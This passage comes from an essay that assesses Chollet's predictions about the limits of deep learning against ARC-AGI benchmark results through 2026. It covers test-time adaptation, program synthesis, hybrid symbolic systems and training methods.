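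The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but less suitable for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a move ago. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than models even after models learned to finish the games.

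At its best-scoring setting, Astra cost about $340 per game on the 55-game test, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and the company spoke of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was also impressed, but thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

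Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorizing them, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar games. Chollet had warned of this in a February 2026 post that a forum commenter quoted. He expected models to master the benchmark in about a year and said that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it directly.

It took about seven months. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said in September that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, which the article doesn't give. He evidently didn't think practice alone explained the result.

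### What made the difference

Chollet attributes the rise since 2024 to test-time adaptation. In Deep Learning with Python, he describes a trained network as a fixed store of small programs, which it can retrieve and blend but cannot combine into new ones. In his account, a larger network only stores more programs, while test-time adaptation lets it combine them into new ones. Every top entry in the foundation's 2024 competition used some form of test-time adaptation. The foundation reported that, as of March 2026, the newest base models still did poorly even on the first version of ARC-AGI.

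On this reading, the 2017 argument held up well. It described networks that answer in one pass with fixed weights, and scaling up such networks failed on ARC-AGI for five years. Written reasoning gets around the limit of a single pass by letting a network take more steps than it has layers.

However, o3 and its successors are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. Chollet had said that reasoning was out of reach for deep learning models, and he made no exception for models that generate intermediate steps before answering. The winners of the 2024 and 2025 competitions even used gradient descent during the test, adjusting a trained network's weights to fit each new puzzle.

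CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu that Chollet and colleagues describe, is even harder to reconcile with the original argument. Chollet had said that gradient descent needs dense sampling, but CompressARC trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's handful of examples. The network has only 76,000 weights, which start out random, and it trains for about 20 minutes without searching through alternatives. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in the benchmark's first version, about twice what Chollet reports for the largest base language models, though perhaps not on the same tasks.

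One of Astra's results also fits his account poorly. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under OpenAI's settings. It could look back over the game so far, so it was still learning as it played, and one could call that test-time adaptation. But in his 2025 chapter, Chollet denies that language models really learn new skills from their input, and says they only retrieve functions they have memorized. If learning from a long record of play counts as adaptation, an ordinary language model can adapt, and the two kinds of system become hard to tell apart.

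### Brittleness

The first post also argued that small changes to an input can break a network. The 2025 edition adds examples from language models. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the trick question in which both weigh one kilo appeared so often in its training data. Chollet writes that companies fixed such failures one prompt at a time without addressing the cause.

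Another example in Deep Learning with Python is a riddle about how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Chollet writes that language models generally get it right with numbers that are common online, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon go wrong with others. He adds that changing the names in a paragraph, or the variable names in code, can make a model perform much worse. He gives no error rates and doesn't name the models, so these examples are weak evidence of how brittle the models of late 2026 are.

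The claim that a network would have to relearn most things about traffic in each new city is harder to settle. The 2025 chapter repeats it, but also lists self-driving cars among the goals toward which engineers are making "visible progress" by combining deep learning with handcrafted models of the world.

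## What became of the predictions

In the second Keras post, Chollet proposed program synthesis as the main remedy for the limits of neural networks. Researchers have tested this proposal more directly than his other predictions, partly because they can use ARC-AGI to compare programs and networks on the same tasks.

### How a machine searches for a program

A program synthesizer needs a specification, a set of primitives, a way to search and a way to check. Suppose the specification says that [3, 1, 2] should become [6, 4, 2] and that [5, 4] should become [10, 8]. The primitives are "sort", "reverse" and "double", which doubles every number in the list. The search tries the shortest programs first. Doubling gives the right answer for [5, 4], but it turns [3, 1, 2] into [6, 2, 4], so it fails the check. No two-step program passes either. Sorting, reversing and then doubling gives the right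 answer for both lists, so the search stops.

Chollet finds the approach attractive because the resulting program works on lists of any length. But the examples have to be well chosen. With only the second pair, the search would have stopped at "double", which is wrong for most lists.

The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 100 primitives there are a million three-step programs, which a computer checking a million per second gets through in one second. There are 100^10, or 10^20, ten-step programs, which would take the same computer about three million years. Chollet writes in Deep Learning with Python that the number grows much faster than exponentially. That is true if each step can act on any earlier result, not just the latest one. The second step then has two possible inputs, the third has three, and so on, so the total for ten steps is 10^20 × 10!, or about 3.6 × 10^26.

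A network that is good at guessing which primitives to try helps far more than a faster computer. If it keeps three options at each of the ten steps, only 3^10 = 59,049 programs remain, and the computer checks them in less than a tenth of a second. But the right primitive has to be among the three every time. If the chance of that is 90% at each step, the search keeps the right program only about 35% of the time. Keeping five options leaves about 9.8 million programs, which take about ten seconds to check. If that raised the chance per step to 97%, the search would keep the right program about 74% of the time.

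The winner of the first ARC competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, wrote a set of grid operations by hand and had the computer try short chains of them by brute force. This almost unguided search solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, while language models at the time scored close to zero.

### Language models as the guide

In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), people wrote the outline of a program and a function to score its results, and a language model rewrote the important part. The system ran each version, kept the ones that scored well and showed some of them to the model as a basis for further attempts. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three points lay on a line. FunSearch found a program that produces 512 such points, up from the previous record of 496.

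AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, extended the method from single functions to whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for this case, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. In both systems the network supplies the intuition and ordinary software does the exact checking, much as Chollet had imagined. Both also work only on problems for which someone can write a scoring function.

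In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not beat ARC-AGI. The results of the next year's competition partly supported them. In their report on ARC Prize 2025, Chollet and colleagues named the "refinement loop" as the year's main theme. A refinement loop repeatedly turns a program into a slightly better one, using a feedback signal. Jeremy Berman's entry evolved programs written in plain English. Eric Pang's evolved Python programs and built up a library of reusable pieces. Another system, SOAR, trained a language model on the records of its own searches, so that the model became better at guiding them.

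However, the report also counts gradient descent on a network's weights as refinement, and it describes a chain of thought as a program in natural language. Under such broad definitions, almost any recent advance counts as a success for program search, including methods that the 2017 post contrasted with it. Papers on searching over explicit programs won several of the 2025 paper awards, but the top score, 24% on ARC-AGI-2, went to one of the teams that used gradient descent during the test.

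In 2026, systems that write code did much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open language model. Several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, using four modest graphics processors and no internet connection. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so program-writing doesn't account for all of it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks and the winner reached 91.25%.

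Code-writing also spread to the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in its mid-year contest to The Duck, a Tufa Labs system in which a small open language model plays by writing and running Python.

Chollet wrongly expected that generating neural networks with built-in loops and other primitives would be far easier than generating source code, but generating source code took off instead. The likely reason is that people have published vast amounts of code, from which a network can learn which programs are worth trying, whereas no comparable collection of such hybrid networks exists. Existing software can also run the code and report errors. The primitives Chollet wanted to build into networks are still useful, but a model can get them by writing code that calls them. For example, he imagined networks with disk storage for long-term memory, and Frieder's agents keep confirmed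 rules and rejected hypotheses in files.

His timing is harder to judge. In 2017 he expected a wave of interest in program synthesis "in the next few years", but in the 2025 chapter he called it "still very niche" and expected it to take off "over the next few decades". By his own later account, the first forecast was too early. The second already looks too slow if coding agents count as program synthesis. An agent that writes a program, runs it on the examples and fixes it is searching for code that meets a specification, though it may try only a few candidates where older methods tried billions. If the term covers only systems with an explicit search algorithm, "niche" is still a fair description.

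### Three hybrids from 2026

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model write its theory of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes code that predicts how each action changes them, and checks the predictions against the moves already made. Finally, it plans inside the program, which uses no moves in the real game.

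With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's standard harness. Zeng and colleagues reported the higher score themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it. They also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. Writing programs doesn't account for the whole difference, because OpenAI's two settings had already raised the same model's score to 38.3%. That leaves about 57 of the 82 points that Schema could account for.

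Other teams did not use such programs. NVIDIA had its agent interact with the games directly because it wanted to test a general-purpose agent without adding an ARC-specific component. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% on private games in a harness without a sandbox for running code. Executable programs may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but a stronger model could do well without them.

AlexNot is purely symbolic and becomes a hybrid only when someone adds a neural network to it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it to see how far a purely symbolic system could get on ARC-AGI-2. It uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples well, which means they must be short and make few errors. Hand-written pattern matchers, based on simple ideas about objects and shapes, guide the search.

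AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol's identical score on the games is a coincidence). Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, compared with about $0.20 for NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition. Case and Danger then combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

NVARC had scored 24.03% alone in 2025. If the two systems succeeded independently of each other, at least one of them would solve about 34% of tasks:

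1 − (1 − 0.2403)(1 − 0.1333) ≈ 0.34

Comparing the combined score with the separate scores suggests that the two systems solve largely different tasks, although the three scores come from different task sets. This supports Chollet's view that the two approaches complement each other, but not his expectation that the whole system would be learned, because people wrote AlexNot's pattern matchers. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and the best 2026 entries scored far higher than the combined system.

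Astra wrote notes on ARC-AGI-3 games in a symbolic notation that nobody had given it. ARC Prize found the notes unusually compact and precise. One note recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. A plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identify coloured parts. ARC Prize called this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language.

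When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox in a separate test, it wrote real software. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Another script checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found the notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He thought they showed a commercial model building and manipulating the kind of explicit representation his critics had dismissed. He also called his reaction very tentative, because OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works.

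The same notes also support the opposite interpretation, that hybrid designs are unnecessary. As far as is publicly known, Astra has no built-in symbolic module, so a network learned to produce the symbols through training. Mathematicians also work better with written notation, and nobody concludes from this that their brains have a separate part for algebra.

Both interpretations can be partly right. Marcus has good evidence that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems, but the notes are poor evidence that engineers have to build symbolic machinery into a model. The notes may not be the main reason Astra succeeded. Astra scored much higher in the harness that also kept its private reasoning, so the notes evidently left out a lot of what it needed. That reasoning may also contain many symbols, but ARC Prize can't see it.

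Astra only partly matches Chollet's forecast. He wanted systems to learn algorithmic abilities with little human involvement, and Astra's shorthand fits this well. But he also expected such abilities to need models that gradient descent could not train as a whole.

### Training, architecture and reuse

| Prediction in 2017 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Search without gradients will train program-like systems | Gradient-based training produced the top ARC Prize scores of 2024 and 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues | Mostly wrong so far |
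| Modules will train separately, with faster backpropagation | Synthetic gradients did not become standard | Wrong so far |
| Software will design model architectures | People designed the dominant architecture, but AlphaEvolve improved the code that trains models | Wrong about architecture, partly right about engineering |
| Systems will reuse what they learned on earlier tasks | Pretrained models are now the usual starting point | Right |
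| Systems will write and share a global library of subroutines | Frieder's agents write reusable scripts, but for their own use | Early signs only |

Chollet was right that gradient descent has no slope to follow when a program simply passes or fails its tests. But the kind of reinforcement learning that became important for language models still uses backpropagation. If p(y) is the probability that a network gives to an output y, and R is the reward for that output, the training program changes the weights in the direction

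R · ∇ log p(y)

averaged over many attempts. Here R only has to be a number. Suppose a model writes a program that passes its tests, so that R = 1. The update makes the model more likely to write that program again. If the program fails and R = 0, that attempt changes nothing. Backpropagation runs through the network that wrote the program and never through the program itself, so the program can contain any number of loops and branches. Frieder used reinforcement learning to train the weights for one submission in each of the two competitions.

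Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation. They add random noise to the weights many times, test each variant and move the weights toward the variants that scored best. Qiu and colleagues showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that this can fine-tune language models with billions of weights, which many in the field had thought impractical. But the researchers started from models that gradient descent had already trained, so the result supports a smaller role for these methods than Chollet had in mind.

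Synthetic gradients were DeepMind's attempt to let parts of a network train without waiting for one another. A small extra network predicts the gradient that a layer would receive from the layers after it, so the layer can update its weights immediately. Chollet expected more work of this kind "in the near future". Developers of large models instead found ways to spread ordinary backpropagation over thousands of chips.

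Automated architecture design had a promising start. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le had one network propose designs for another and used the accuracy of each trained design as the reward. They trained 12,800 designs for one small image dataset. Chollet recognized that training every candidate from scratch is extremely wasteful. A single training run for a language model can cost many millions of dollars, which makes a search on that scale impractical.

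The transformer became the standard instead. Google researchers had designed it by hand and published it a month before Chollet's posts went online. In the 2025 edition, Chollet complained that the field had used the same architecture for over seven years. Researchers still design alternatives by hand. Chollet and colleagues gave their top 2025 paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer. With only 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

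Automation has made more progress on the code around the architecture. AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The reduction is small, but it came from a language model improving how language models are trained, which goes beyond the tuning of layer sizes that Chollet took as his starting point.

Chollet's prediction about reuse was the most successful. He had noticed that a network trained to translate both English into German and French into Italian did better at each than a network trained on one pair, and he expected systems to draw routinely on earlier tasks. Language models take reuse much further, since one pretrained network serves for translation, programming and thousands of other tasks. He also expected developers to reuse architectures and training procedures, and they now routinely start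 from a published model and its code.

The shared library of subroutines is less advanced. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions while it plays. In earlier tests on two Pokémon games, it started with no stored memories or hand-made tools and reached the early to middle stages. Astra's maze programs were also small libraries, but specific to one game. Chollet's 2025 chapter describes a much larger, permanent library that every AI system adds to and draws on, so that any problem would need solving only once.
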